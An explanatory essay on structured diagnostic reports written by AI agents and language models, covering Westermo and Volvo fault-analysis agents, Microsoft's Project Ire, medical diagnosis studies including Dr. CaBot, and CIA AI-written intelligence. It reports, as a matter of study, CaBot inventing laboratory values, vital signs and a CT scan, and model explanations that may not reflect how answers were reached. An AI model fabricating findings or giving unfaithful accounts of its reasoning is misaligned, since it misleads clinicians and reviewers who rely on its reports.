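Engineers can often check an agent's explanation of a software fault directly, by opening the log it cites or by changing the code and rerunning the test. Westermo and Volvo have tried language-model agents on their own failures, and Microsoft has built one that investigates unknown programs and decides whether they are malicious. All three companies' agents produce structured reports, but the reports differ greatly in how much space they leave for contrary evidence and rejected causes.

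### The report at Westermo

The Swedish company Westermo makes network devices and tests them automatically every night. When a test fails, the cause may be in the device's software, the testing software or the test equipment, and signs of it may be scattered across the logs of several devices. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that investigate these failures.

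One system uses a single agent for everything. In the other, a coordinating agent divides the work among four more, which handle the test details, the devices, the logs and the report. Both systems use GPT-5.4 and the same data. They start from the failed test, look up its details, identify the devices involved and fetch their logs. They keep searching and reading until the model decides it has enough evidence, and then write a report. The team set out these steps in a prompt instead of fixing them in code, so the model chooses its own searches.

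The report has seven fields, most of which have some counterpart in Directive 203:

| Field | Content | Counterpart in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Root Cause | The most likely cause | Judgment |
| Confidence | How confident the agent is in that cause | Likelihood or analytic confidence (the field doesn't specify which) |
| Evidence | The most relevant log entries that support the cause | Underlying information |
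| Reasoning Steps | How the agent interpreted the evidence | Logical argument |
| Next Steps | Ways to confirm, investigate or fix the fault | Indicators, in part |
| Assumptions | Conditions the agent relied on but did not verify | Assumptions |
| Limitations | Missing information and other constraints | Quality of sources |

The form has no field for contrary evidence or rejected causes. The analyst in the factory example could have used it to report the repair vans and her assumption about payment on delivery, but she would have had no obvious place for the late payments or the case against a cash shortage. An agent could mention such things under Reasoning Steps, but the form doesn't require it to.

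### What six engineers made of it

The team used two real failures to refine the systems and two others to test them. Each system analysed each test failure 30 times, which gave 120 reports. Six Westermo employees, including developers, a release manager and a project manager, then rated one report from each system for each failure.

| | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | about 40 seconds | about 130 seconds |
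| Cost per report | about 0.75 kronor | 1.5–1.75 kronor |
| Agreement between repeated runs | higher on both failures | lower on both failures |
| Median ratings, first failure | higher on all six questions | |
| Median ratings, second failure | | higher on all six questions |

The questions covered correctness, reasoning, the realism of the proposed fix, clarity, usefulness and trust. The largest differences were in usefulness, where the single agent led by 1.5 points on the first failure and trailed by 2 on the second. Each engineer saw only one of the 30 reports that a system had written about a failure, so the choice of report could explain the reversal. In the discussion afterwards, most participants saw no systematic difference between the two systems. The case for the single agent therefore rests on its speed, cost and stability.

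Nobody had independently established the true causes of the two test failures, so the correctness ratings record what the engineers believed, and the experiment can't show how often either system was right.

The engineers found the Confidence field hard to interpret, understandably, since Jansson and colleagues describe its values as uncalibrated. The team had a more informative figure, the level of agreement among the 30 reports. A language model grouped reports that named essentially the same cause, and the largest group's share of the total was the measure of agreement. An engineer could get a rough version of this figure by running the single agent ten times, which would take about seven minutes and cost 7.5 kronor, less than a US dollar. A cause that appeared in only three of the ten runs would deserve little trust, though even strong agreement wouldn't prove a cause right.

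The Evidence field was among the most popular. Engineers used it to find relevant log entries even when they rejected the agent's proposed cause. They liked Reasoning Steps much less. One participant found that field unnatural to read because they probably couldn't explain their own reasoning steps, much like the physicians who couldn't justify their rules to Clancey. Participants suggested hiding Reasoning Steps, Assumptions and Limitations until a reader asks for them. This would make the report quicker to read, but it could hide an assumption that the conclusion depends on.

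They also worried about reports that are plausible but wrong. One engineer said that if an agent describes part of the system as normal, a reader might not think to look there. The agent has in effect rejected a possible cause without giving a reason that the reader can examine.

### Ranked causes for driverless trucks

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless trucks in mines. When something goes wrong with one, someone files a short ticket with an approximate time and sometimes a theory about the cause, and engineers get a recording of several gigabytes. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials, a single agent tended to adopt the reporter's theory or settle on the first plausible explanation. It cites a study by Riddell and colleagues of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs, in which agents rarely gave up an early theory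 or a hint from the prompt, even when later evidence contradicted it.

Their system works in three phases:

1. It rewrites the ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms and stores any theory separately. It then finds the last normal moment and the first error in the recording, and builds a timeline of events around them.
2. Up to five analyst agents study the incident in separate sessions. One builds a fault tree, which works back from the symptom through the combinations of conditions that could produce it. Another looks for less obvious causes, a third traces the program code, and a fourth checks recent changes to the code. The fifth runs only if the ticket contained a theory, and it alone sees that theory.
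3. The system merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism. Another agent rates each one on five criteria, such as how much it explains and how the evidence for and against it balances. A fixed formula combines those ratings with the number of analysts who proposed the hypothesis.

Every hypothesis must include at least one item of contrary evidence or a statement that the AI analyst found none. This goes further than Directive 203, which requires human analysts only to consider contrary information. The AI analysts don't rate their own hypotheses, because the team considers language models' stated confidence poorly calibrated.

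### Twelve incidents with known fixes

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 incidents that engineers had already solved, so unlike the Westermo team, they could compare each hypothesis with the actual repair. They gave the system the code as it stood just before the fix. For comparison, a single agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 5) and tools also proposed three causes for each incident.

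| Correct location among the top three hypotheses | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| File | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A difference of two cases could easily come from variation between runs. The system with several analysts also had a much larger budget, so the comparison can't show whether it did better because of the division of labour or because it did more work.

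A system can find the right file without explaining the fault. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes rated the system's top three hypotheses for each of 12 incidents. The team counted a hypothesis as accepted if an engineer following it would have made a change in the right place. The more lenient engineer accepted a hypothesis in nine cases. The stricter one did so in only four, and accepted nothing that the other rejected. In the remaining three cases, neither engineer accepted the system's explanation, even though the system had named a file or module that the fix changed.

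The ranking is also a weak guide to which hypotheses engineers will accept. The lenient engineer accepted the top-ranked hypothesis in seven of nine cases, compared with 4.7 expected by chance. For the stricter engineer, the order was no better than chance. Across all 36 hypotheses, the system's score had almost no correlation with the engineers' average rating (.02). Like INTERNIST-1's score, it compares hypotheses within one incident, so readers can't treat it as a likelihood.

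The timeline was more dependable. Each engineer judged that in nine cases it at least narrowed the search to the right area. Neither thought any timeline would have misled them, although they gave these ratings after seeing the fix. As at Westermo, the evidence was useful even when the diagnosis was wrong.

### The reporter's theory

Six of the 12 tickets contained a theory from the reporter. In all six, the hypothesis from the analyst who had seen the theory reached the top three. The theory may have kept its influence despite the precautions, but the analyst had to look for evidence both for and against it, and could reach a different conclusion.

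In one case, a truck tilted on a ramp during a test with its dump body raised, and a safety check stopped it. After someone restarted it remotely, it finished dumping its load while still tilted. The reporter suspected the test's unloading spot. While trying to disprove this theory, an analyst found that the restart had created a new safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and that the truck could finish dumping before then. Three other analysts, who had not seen the reporter's theory, found the same defect, and the merged hypothesis ranked first.

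The analyst that saw the reporter's theory also contributed to an accepted hypothesis in four of the six cases, so its hypotheses often deserved their places in the top three. In one of those four cases, it was the only analyst to find the cause, and both engineers gave its hypothesis the highest rating. Discarding the reporter's theory would probably have meant missing that cause.

In another case, the reporter's theory was misleading. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a drop, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen it briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses did the same. The real fault was that the truck searched for dangerous ground only below a certain speed, so briefly exceeding the limit had switched the search off. One of the analysts who had not seen the theory worked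 this out from the neutral description, which still mentioned the excess speed.

These cases support assessing alternatives independently, but they don't isolate the effect of doing so. The team did not run a version in which all the analysts saw the theory, and the single agent clearly accepted a false one in only this case.

The system ranked the correct explanation of the drop third because only one analyst had proposed it. In ACH, a hypothesis gains no support from the number of people who proposed it. Agreement between analysts is worth something when they work separately, but these analysts use the same language model and start from the same timeline, so their conclusions can share one weak point, as with the ship in the DIVE demonstration. The timeline records departures from normal behaviour, so it may not show that a message is missing, and all the analysts could overlook the same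 cause.

### Project Ire and its chain of evidence

In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that classifies program files as malicious or benign without information about their origin. It reverse engineers each file, which means working out what the program does without its source code.

According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, standard tools first identify the type of file and map the order in which its parts can run. A language model then uses further tools to analyse each important function (a small working unit of the program) and adds each result to a "chain of evidence", which reviewers can read later. Before the agent gives its verdict, it can use a validator, a tool that compares the claims in the draft report with the chain and also draws on statements by human malware experts.

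In one published report, the agent analyzed a program that shuts down antivirus software. It correctly identified the functions that find and stop the antivirus programs, but wrongly suggested that another function might be there to obstruct investigators. The validator found no support for this claim. The final report kept the claim but warned that the agent could not fully validate it, so a reviewer would know to check it.

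Microsoft tested the agent on Windows drivers, which are programs that let the system control hardware, and on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools could not classify. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the agent flags.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | .98 | .89 |
| Recall | .83 | .26 |
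| Benign files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

The hard files are the better test, because they were newer than the language models' training data. The published rates imply that slightly more than half of the files in each set were malicious, so it is possible to estimate the results for every 1,000 files:

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and flagged | 450 | 145 |
| Malicious and missed | 90 | 410 |
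| Benign and flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Benign and not flagged | 450 | 425 |

A "malicious" verdict was therefore reliable in both tests. A "benign" verdict was right about 83% of the time for the drivers (450 of 540), but only about half the time for the hard files (425 of 835). A security team could reasonably act on a "malicious" verdict but should not treat a "benign" one as clearance. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* wrongly reported that the agent caught nearly nine in ten of the malicious hard files; it caught about a quarter. In the same article, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, mentions several cases in which the agent contradicted a human expert and was right, but he gives no figure for the cases in which the expert was right.

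Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, from June 2026, describes a later success, in which the agent judged a file malicious when only one of 72 security products on a public scanning site had flagged it. One function made the malware start whenever the user logged in, but its name suggested that it dealt with a driver for intercepting network traffic. The agent reported the name as suspicious but did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. The file also contained text naming a known hacking group. The agent did not attribute the file to that group, which was sensible because a malware author can plant such text to mislead an investigator.

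The example is encouraging, but it is a single file, which Microsoft's researchers picked because its behaviour matched a published description of the malware. It doesn't update the recall of .26. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still gives only the results for drivers. It also describes the validator as "enforcing calibration", meaning that the validator keeps claims within the evidence. Neither of the two reports in the 2025 announcement gives a probability that could be checked for calibration in the statistical sense.

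### What engineers could check

| | Westermo | Volvo | Project Ire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | No field | Required for each hypothesis | Doubtful claims flagged, but no case for the file being benign |
| Rejected causes | No field | Lower-ranked hypotheses kept on file | No separate discussion of the opposite verdict |
| Expression of confidence | Uncalibrated value | Rank within one incident | A verdict, sometimes with "likely" |

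Volvo's system has the fullest report, but nobody has evaluated whether the contrary evidence that sets it apart is accurate or useful. The two engineers who rated its output saw only each hypothesis and the code it pointed to, because the team wanted to hide the ranking from them. A model that has to supply an objection may also choose a weak one.

A similar requirement would improve Project Ire's reports. One of them lists a function that requests web pages as a possible sign of malware because the program could use it to receive commands. The report doesn't mention that many harmless programs also request web pages, so the function has little diagnostic value in Heuer's sense.

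Engineers could verify most of the positive claims in all three kinds of report by looking up a log entry, reading the suspected code or examining a function that the agent had described. This still took some effort at Westermo, where wrong times in some reports made the log entries hard to find, and participants asked for direct links.

The engineers had to trust that the agent had not missed anything important. At Westermo, the model itself determined when to stop searching. One report mentioned a limit on how many log entries the agent could retrieve. The engineers found this confusing and irrelevant to the failure, but it was one of the few clues that the agent might not have examined everything. Project Ire's validator can catch a claim that goes beyond the chain of evidence, but if the agent never examined a function, the chain contains nothing about it for the validator to check.

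Engineers also had to trust that the reports reflected how the agents reached their conclusions, since none of the three teams describes removing a piece of evidence and running the agent again to see whether its answer changed.

This matters less for an ordinary software fault, because an engineer can make the proposed repair and see whether the failure returns. Seegers and colleagues suggest automating part of this check by running each hypothesis in a simulator. A security team has no equivalent test for a "benign" verdict, since a malicious program may behave harmlessly while anyone is observing it.

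## Diagnostic write-ups by machines and by physicians

Doctors often learn from an operation, a biopsy or an autopsy whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a security team may never learn whether a file was harmless. Doctors also write down the diseases they considered, in a list called a differential diagnosis. Researchers can therefore give a doctor and a program the same case and grade both write-ups against a known answer.

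The *New England Journal of Medicine* has, since 1923, published cases in which an expert discusses a patient before the patient's doctors reveal what they found. The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 used some of these cases.

In a case from October 2025, a 36-year-old man who drank heavily had a fever, abdominal pain, trouble breathing and bacteria in his blood. Scans showed an odd bridge of tissue between his small intestine and his right kidney. The expert, Gurpreet Dhaliwal, suspected that the man had swallowed something while drunk and it had pierced his intestine. The objects people most often swallow by accident, such as coins, batteries and small bones, usually show up on scans, and these scans showed none. An object made from a plant would not show up, so Dhaliwal proposed a wooden toothpick. Doctors found one running through the intestine into the kidney.

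Researchers studying such write-ups can grade whether the diagnosis is right, whether the listed findings are correct and complete, and whether the reasons for excluding other diagnoses hold. Dhaliwal's diagnosis was right. To grade the findings, a reviewer would check that the scans showed no object and that the write-up omitted nothing important. To grade the exclusion of a coin, she would have to decide whether a coin would have been visible. A program could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could correctly name the toothpick but reject a coin because the patient would remember swallowing one, which is a poor reason because a drunk man might not notice.

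### The structured reflection grid

Structured reflection is an exercise in which physicians write down what supports and what opposes each diagnosis they are considering. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, turned it into a test. For each case, the physician fills in a grid:

| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | up to 1 each |
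| Findings that support each diagnosis | up to 2 per diagnosis |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis, including expected ones that are absent | up to 2 per diagnosis |
| The most likely diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or less specific one |
| Up to three next steps, such as tests | up to 2 |

The published median scores are consistent with a maximum of 19 points, including 12 for findings and 2 for the final diagnosis. A physician who chose the wrong final diagnosis could therefore score 17 out of 19, or 89%.

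The grid is less demanding than Heuer's matrix, because a physician can list a finding against one diagnosis without considering whether it also counts against the other two.

The trial took place in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, 26 of them fully trained and 24 still in training. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case, with a prompt they had refined beforehand. Two physicians graded each grid without knowing which group it came from.

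| | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with normal sources | 74% | 63–84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 66–87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with normal sources, but that estimate is based on only 18 grids and has a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

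Part of GPT-4's lead may come from filling in the grid more fully. The physicians spent about nine minutes on a case, and an empty entry scored zero. The main results combine all the entries into one total, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was better at finding contrary evidence. The grid also has no place to explain why the findings against a diagnosis were strong enough to reject it, so the graders could mark an opposing finding as correct but couldn't grade the decision to reject the diagnosis because of it.

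The trial didn't test why physicians with access to GPT-4 failed to match its score. A follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same kind of questions with a version of GPT-4 adapted for working with physicians. Some physicians read the model's opinion before analysing the case, and others gave the model their own diagnosis before asking for its opinion. Both groups did better than physicians working without the model. But when the physician went first, the model's opinion was often biased towards the physician's diagnosis, even though the model had been instructed to ignore that diagnosis.

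### How Dr. CaBot writes a discussion

GPT-4 only had to fill in a grid. Dr. CaBot, a system from Harvard Medical School, writes a full discussion like the ones the *New England Journal* prints, with a reasoned list of diagnoses and citations. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, describe how it works:

1. CaBot compares the new case with more than 6,000 earlier ones and picks the two most similar, normally from within two years of the new case.
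2. It gives o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the experts' discussions of those two cases as examples of style.
3. The model can then search a library of about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading clinical journals, up to 25 times. The search converts each abstract and query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest abstracts.
4. The model writes the discussion. It can also produce narrated slides, complete with "um" and "uh".

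At a demonstration in July 2025, CaBot and a human expert discussed a man with a fever, swollen ankles, a rash and nodules in his lungs. The expert began with the main symptoms and asked which diseases cause all of them. CaBot built its list of possible diagnoses around the pattern of the nodules, and took the absence of lung cavities as evidence against tuberculosis. Both settled on Löfgren syndrome, a form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis.

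In the Harvard article *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, Caruso credits CaBot with spelling out its "thought process", but CaBot's written discussion may not describe that process faithfully. The team instructed the model to reproduce the style of experts' explanations, so it may describe steps it didn't take, as Claude did when it explained how it did addition. A log of CaBot's searches would be closer to a record of the steps it took.

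Buckley and colleagues tested o3 on 377 cases. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of them and included it among ten suggestions in 84%. In an earlier study of 302 such cases, the corresponding figures for 20 internal-medicine physicians who could search the internet were 24% and 45%. Those physicians were generalists, and the experts who write the published discussions do much better. On cases from the 2000s and 2010s, scored by a different measure, o3 was right in 87% and the experts in 86%.

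The team also removed normal results from the cases, such as a statement that the patient had no swollen lymph nodes. The share of cases in which models ranked the right diagnosis first then fell by an average of 4 to 5 percentage points. This form of the repair-van test indicates that models use the absence of expected signs, although it can't establish that any particular reason in a write-up affected the diagnosis.

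### The blinded comparison

Five internal-medicine physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and guessed which was which. The pairs came from 27 recent cases. The physicians were right in 16 of 62 trials (26%), compared with about 31 expected by chance.

If the texts had been indistinguishable, the physicians would have been right about half the time. They did worse, so they seem to have noticed real differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. One physician found a human expert's discussion so verbose and hard to follow that they would have been shocked to learn a physician had written it.

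In 44 of the trials, the physicians also rated both discussions from 1 to 5 on overall quality, diagnostic justification, citations and how well they would engage a learner. CaBot scored consistently higher on all four. But the physicians usually thought CaBot's text was the human one, so any preference for human experts would have raised CaBot's ratings. The ratings were also general impressions, so a 4 for justification doesn't show whether the patient had every finding listed or whether each disease was correctly rejected.

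The journal printed CaBot's discussion of the toothpick case beside Dhaliwal's. According to NEJM Clinician, the two worked independently, and the editors published CaBot's text verbatim, errors included. In a note, an editor warned that nobody had checked the text for correctness.

Commentators disagree on whether CaBot's diagnosis was right. Caruso describes it as comparable to Dhaliwal's, while UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025) calls Dhaliwal correct and CaBot incorrect. Neither is neutral, since Harvard built CaBot and Dhaliwal works at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They may also be applying different standards. An answer that identified the infection and a damaged intestine but missed the toothpick, which the doctors had to remove, might still earn one of the two points in Goh and colleagues' grid.

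### What the 2026 studies graded

The best-known study of 2026 appeared in *Science* in April. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the *New England Journal*. The model's list of diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases. Two physicians graded the lists and agreed on 84% of them, so even this simplest kind of grading involves judgment.

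The study also used 76 real emergency-department cases. According to epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the patient's first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for two physicians. Two other physicians graded the answers and, according to Fortune (2026), didn't know which came from the model. These figures are good evidence about the diagnoses, but they don't measure the quality of the reasons given for them.

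Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a less favorable result from another study, by the hospital group Mass General Brigham. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Arya Rao, the lead author, said the models do well once the data are complete but struggle at the start of a case.

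Buckley and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they revealed their cases in stages. After the first stage, o3's list contained the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases. This is consistent with the emergency-department result, because a model can be weak early in a case and still do better than physicians with the same information. A list that contains the right disease can still be inappropriate, for instance if it omits a dangerous alternative that a doctor should rule out first.

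*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) graded the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models. The two scores had a correlation of .85 across 3,033 answers. The study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. To score well on reasoning, a model had to come close to an expert panel's reasoning, which is hard to do while arguing for a different disease. A model could also recognise the disease from a pattern and then write sensible reasons for it.

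Other researchers have rated parts of the reasoning separately. The scoring guide in *CLExEval* (2026) has separate scales for the diagnosis, the use of evidence from the case, the alternatives and the clarity of the writing. It gives full marks on the alternatives scale for systematically assessing three to five diseases. In *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), a study of psychiatric diagnosis, 12 medical experts rated whether a model used both positive and negative information and whether it systematically listed and excluded other diagnoses.

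| Test | Diagnosis | Findings | Reasons for excluding alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial | 2 of 19 points | 12 of 19 points | Not graded |
| CaBot blinded comparison | No separate score | Part of a general rating for justification | Part of the same rating |
| Emergency cases | Graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Inpatient cases | Graded | Part of one reasoning score | Part of the same score |
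| Psychiatric experts' ratings | No separate score | One rating for positive and negative information | One rating for listing and excluding alternatives |

The psychiatric ratings come closest to grading the exclusions, but a single rating covers all the diagnoses a model ruled out. A model that rejected four diseases for good reasons and a fifth for a bad one might still score well, even if the fifth was the disease the patient had.

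Grading each statement separately would avoid this. Buckley and colleagues' benchmark includes such a task, in which a model lists ten diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and another model compares these statements with those in the expert's discussion. Suppose the expert made 20 statements, the model makes 40, and 12 match. The model has found 60% of the expert's statements, and 30% of its own have a match. The other 28 aren't necessarily wrong, because a correct finding counts against the model if the expert left it out. The model is also graded against the expert's statements even when the expert is mistaken about the disease.

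Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agents on patients' records and counted a correct verdict as "defect-free" only if the investigation behind it was sound. The best agent was right in 76.1% of cases. Counting only defect-free verdicts lowered the agents' scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed their ranking. Every agent was also too ready to give a definite answer when the record couldn't settle the question.

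### Citations and invented findings

A citation can be wrong because the paper doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Buckley and colleagues tested a related skill by giving models 1,076 passages from published cases with the citation hidden and asking for ten papers that might be the missing citation.

| Model | Found the paper the expert had cited |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 49% |
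| o3, from memory | 32% |
| o4-mini, from memory | 25% |
| o4-mini, with a search of abstracts | 47% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, from memory | 16% |

Searching nearly doubled o4-mini's score, which supports the decision to give CaBot a library. But these figures aren't error rates for citations in medical answers, because a model scored nothing for suggesting a different, equally good paper and didn't have to use the paper correctly. The library makes CaBot less likely to cite papers that don't exist, but the search covers only abstracts, so a reader should still check any claim that depends on a detail in the full paper. The physicians who preferred CaBot's citations gave them a single rating per discussion, which is much weaker evidence than a count of the citations that supported their claims.

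Invented findings are more dangerous, because a doctor may base treatment on them. In 2025 a physician gave CaBot a loose description of a real patient with abdominal pain and vomiting, without test results. CaBot made up laboratory values, vital signs, an examination and a CT scan, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. The patient actually had a twisted bowel. When given a formal summary of the same patient's hospital visit, CaBot apparently invented nothing and diagnosed a blocked small intestine, which was much closer.

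One patient can't show how often this happens, but the example reveals a limitation of the blinded comparison. The *New England Journal*'s cases are complete and carefully edited, so there are few missing facts for a model to fill in, whereas ordinary notes are full of gaps. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes Medieval, an evaluation by Chen and colleagues in which blinded experts recorded fabricated medical facts in answers to 685 real and simulated clinical questions.

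### Whether graders reward good writing

Graders may mistake a well-written discussion for a well-reasoned one. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence in answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. This concern applies especially to CaBot, because its designers refined it with physicians' feedback until it sounded more like an expert, and physicians then rated the result.

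Physicians interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) noticed that models were often more polite and gave more elaborate explanations, but said that a correct diagnosis mattered more than style. They may be right about their priorities, but a grader can apply that standard only if she knows the correct diagnosis. She has to judge the rest of the argument by what sounds reasonable to her.

Several designs reduce the problem. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) used two language models to grade accuracy and gave them only the proposed diagnosis and the true one, so the style of the explanation couldn't affect the score. This works only for grading the diagnosis. Goh and colleagues' grid also reduces the effect of style on how findings are graded, because physicians and GPT-4 filled in the same short entries and graders marked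 each one against set criteria. GPT-4's lead in that trial is therefore unlikely to come from eloquence, though it may come partly from thoroughness.

Knowing the answer can also bias a grader, because reasoning looks better when it leads to the right disease. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations for false logic and inaccuracies without seeing the correct answer or the original question. Hiding the answer kept it from influencing them, but without the question they couldn't notice an invented symptom or an important finding that GPT-4 had ignored.

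A future comparison could combine these precautions by having an editor transfer CaBot's and the expert's arguments into identical grids, adding a column for why each rejected diagnosis fails. Graders would check every entry against the patient's record before learning the answer. The editor could also plant a few false findings and bad reasons in both sets of grids so researchers could measure how many errors the graders miss.

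## Intelligence assessments written by language models

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on April 9, 2026, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dates the report to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects.

### What the CIA disclosed

News outlets differ on how much people contributed to the CIA report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says people were not involved. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". Defense One says only that AI generated it. None of the three quotes Ellis on this. Someone presumably set the task and chose what the system could read, so "without humans" probably refers to the writing.

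It isn't clear what kind of report it was, either. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by a technologist who heard the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. The other accounts don't mention the directorate. Its reports mostly pass on what a source said, while a separate directorate writes the assessments. Directive 203 applies to analytic products, so if the blog post is right, the report may have contained no estimates of likelihood, alternatives or judgments of its own.

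The accounts also don't give the report's subject, the model, the sources it drew on, who read it or whether anyone checked it first, so the public has no way to judge it. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, didn't mention the report in a long speech on technology that June. He did say that good intelligence requires good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

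Ellis said the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but he said they would not do analysts' thinking for them. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents.

Drafting a judgment is hard to separate from thinking it through. An analyst who starts from a finished sentence saying that a breakdown is likely may never list the other possibilities. If the same model drafts and checks a judgment, it may miss the same things both times. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, attributes four open questions to Ellis: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to distinguish it from human judgment, and what standards should govern its use in finished intelligence.

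### The Belfer Center proposal

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) argues that analysts are unlikely to meet Directive 203 with an AI tool unless the tool itself can meet certain conditions. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out these conditions for the two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards that seemed easiest to test. One covers separating information, assumptions and judgments, and the other covers alternatives.

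| Part of the standard | What the tool must do | Example from the silent factory |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Cite the source documents so that an analyst can check them | Link to the photograph of the vans |
| Information | Mark exact wording taken from a source | Quote what the supplier said about the late payment |
| Information | Give facts without interpreting them, unless asked | "A repair contractor's vans are at the gate", not "repairs are under way" |
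| Assumptions | Separate facts from interpretations, and give the grounds for each interpretation | Cite evidence that suppliers stop delivering to customers who can't pay |
| Assumptions | Keep assumptions consistent, and update them when new information arrives | Drop "the factory pays on delivery" if an invoice shows that it paid in advance |
| Judgments | Follow the required format and be plausible | Label the judgment, the facts and the assumptions separately |
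| Alternatives | Meet all the conditions above, and explain why the alternative is weaker | Name the evidence against a cash shortage |

McMahon uses a surveillance report as an example of unwanted interpretation. The tool should record that the suspect ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, not only that he drove "evasively".

Like Heuer, McMahon goes further than the directive by asking for the reasons against each alternative. His list is otherwise less demanding. He left out indicators and the effect of a wrong assumption to keep it simple. He also set no conditions for the standard on uncertainty, so a tool could meet every condition in the table while stating a meaningless likelihood and confidence level.

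He thought AI tools might well meet his conditions and recommended an experiment to find out, but didn't report one. He also wanted tools to follow principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, including one that explanations should correctly reflect how a system produced its output. Directive 203 doesn't require this faithfulness even of people. Faithfulness is also the hardest requirement to meet, since a model fails it even in simple addition if it says it carried the 1 but did the sum another way.

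To keep analysts responsible for their analysis, McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to Directive 203 that would require them to rely on their own independent judgment when using generative AI and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. A report written with no human analyst could not comply, however good it was. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* points out that every agency has to evaluate its products against the directive, and that an evaluator with doubts could always ask the author which source supported a sentence or why she had rejected an alternative. A generated report has no author to ask, and if the evaluator asks the model instead, its reply may not reflect how it reached its conclusions.

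### An assessment that meets the directive in form only

The following assessment is invented. Suppose a language model has the same file on the valve factory as the human analyst, and writes this:

> A machine at the factory has likely broken down. Multiple sources indicate that repairs are under way. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests on sources of varying reliability. We assume that the factory's managers are acting rationally. We considered a strike and a cash shortage, but both are unlikely because the evidence points to a breakdown. Some information is inconsistent with this judgment, and new reporting could change it.

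An evaluator with a checklist would find nearly everything the directive asks for. The likelihood comes from the approved list, the confidence level is in a separate sentence, and the assessment includes sources, an assumption, alternatives, contrary information and a statement about what could change. Most of these are empty:

| Wording | What it appears to supply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
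| "Multiple sources indicate that repairs are under way" | Underlying information | Only the photographs show the vans, and nobody has seen a repair. This is an inference presented as a fact. |
| "Moderate confidence … sources of varying reliability" | Analytic confidence and its basis | The reason would fit almost any file. It omits the main weakness, which is that nobody has been inside. |
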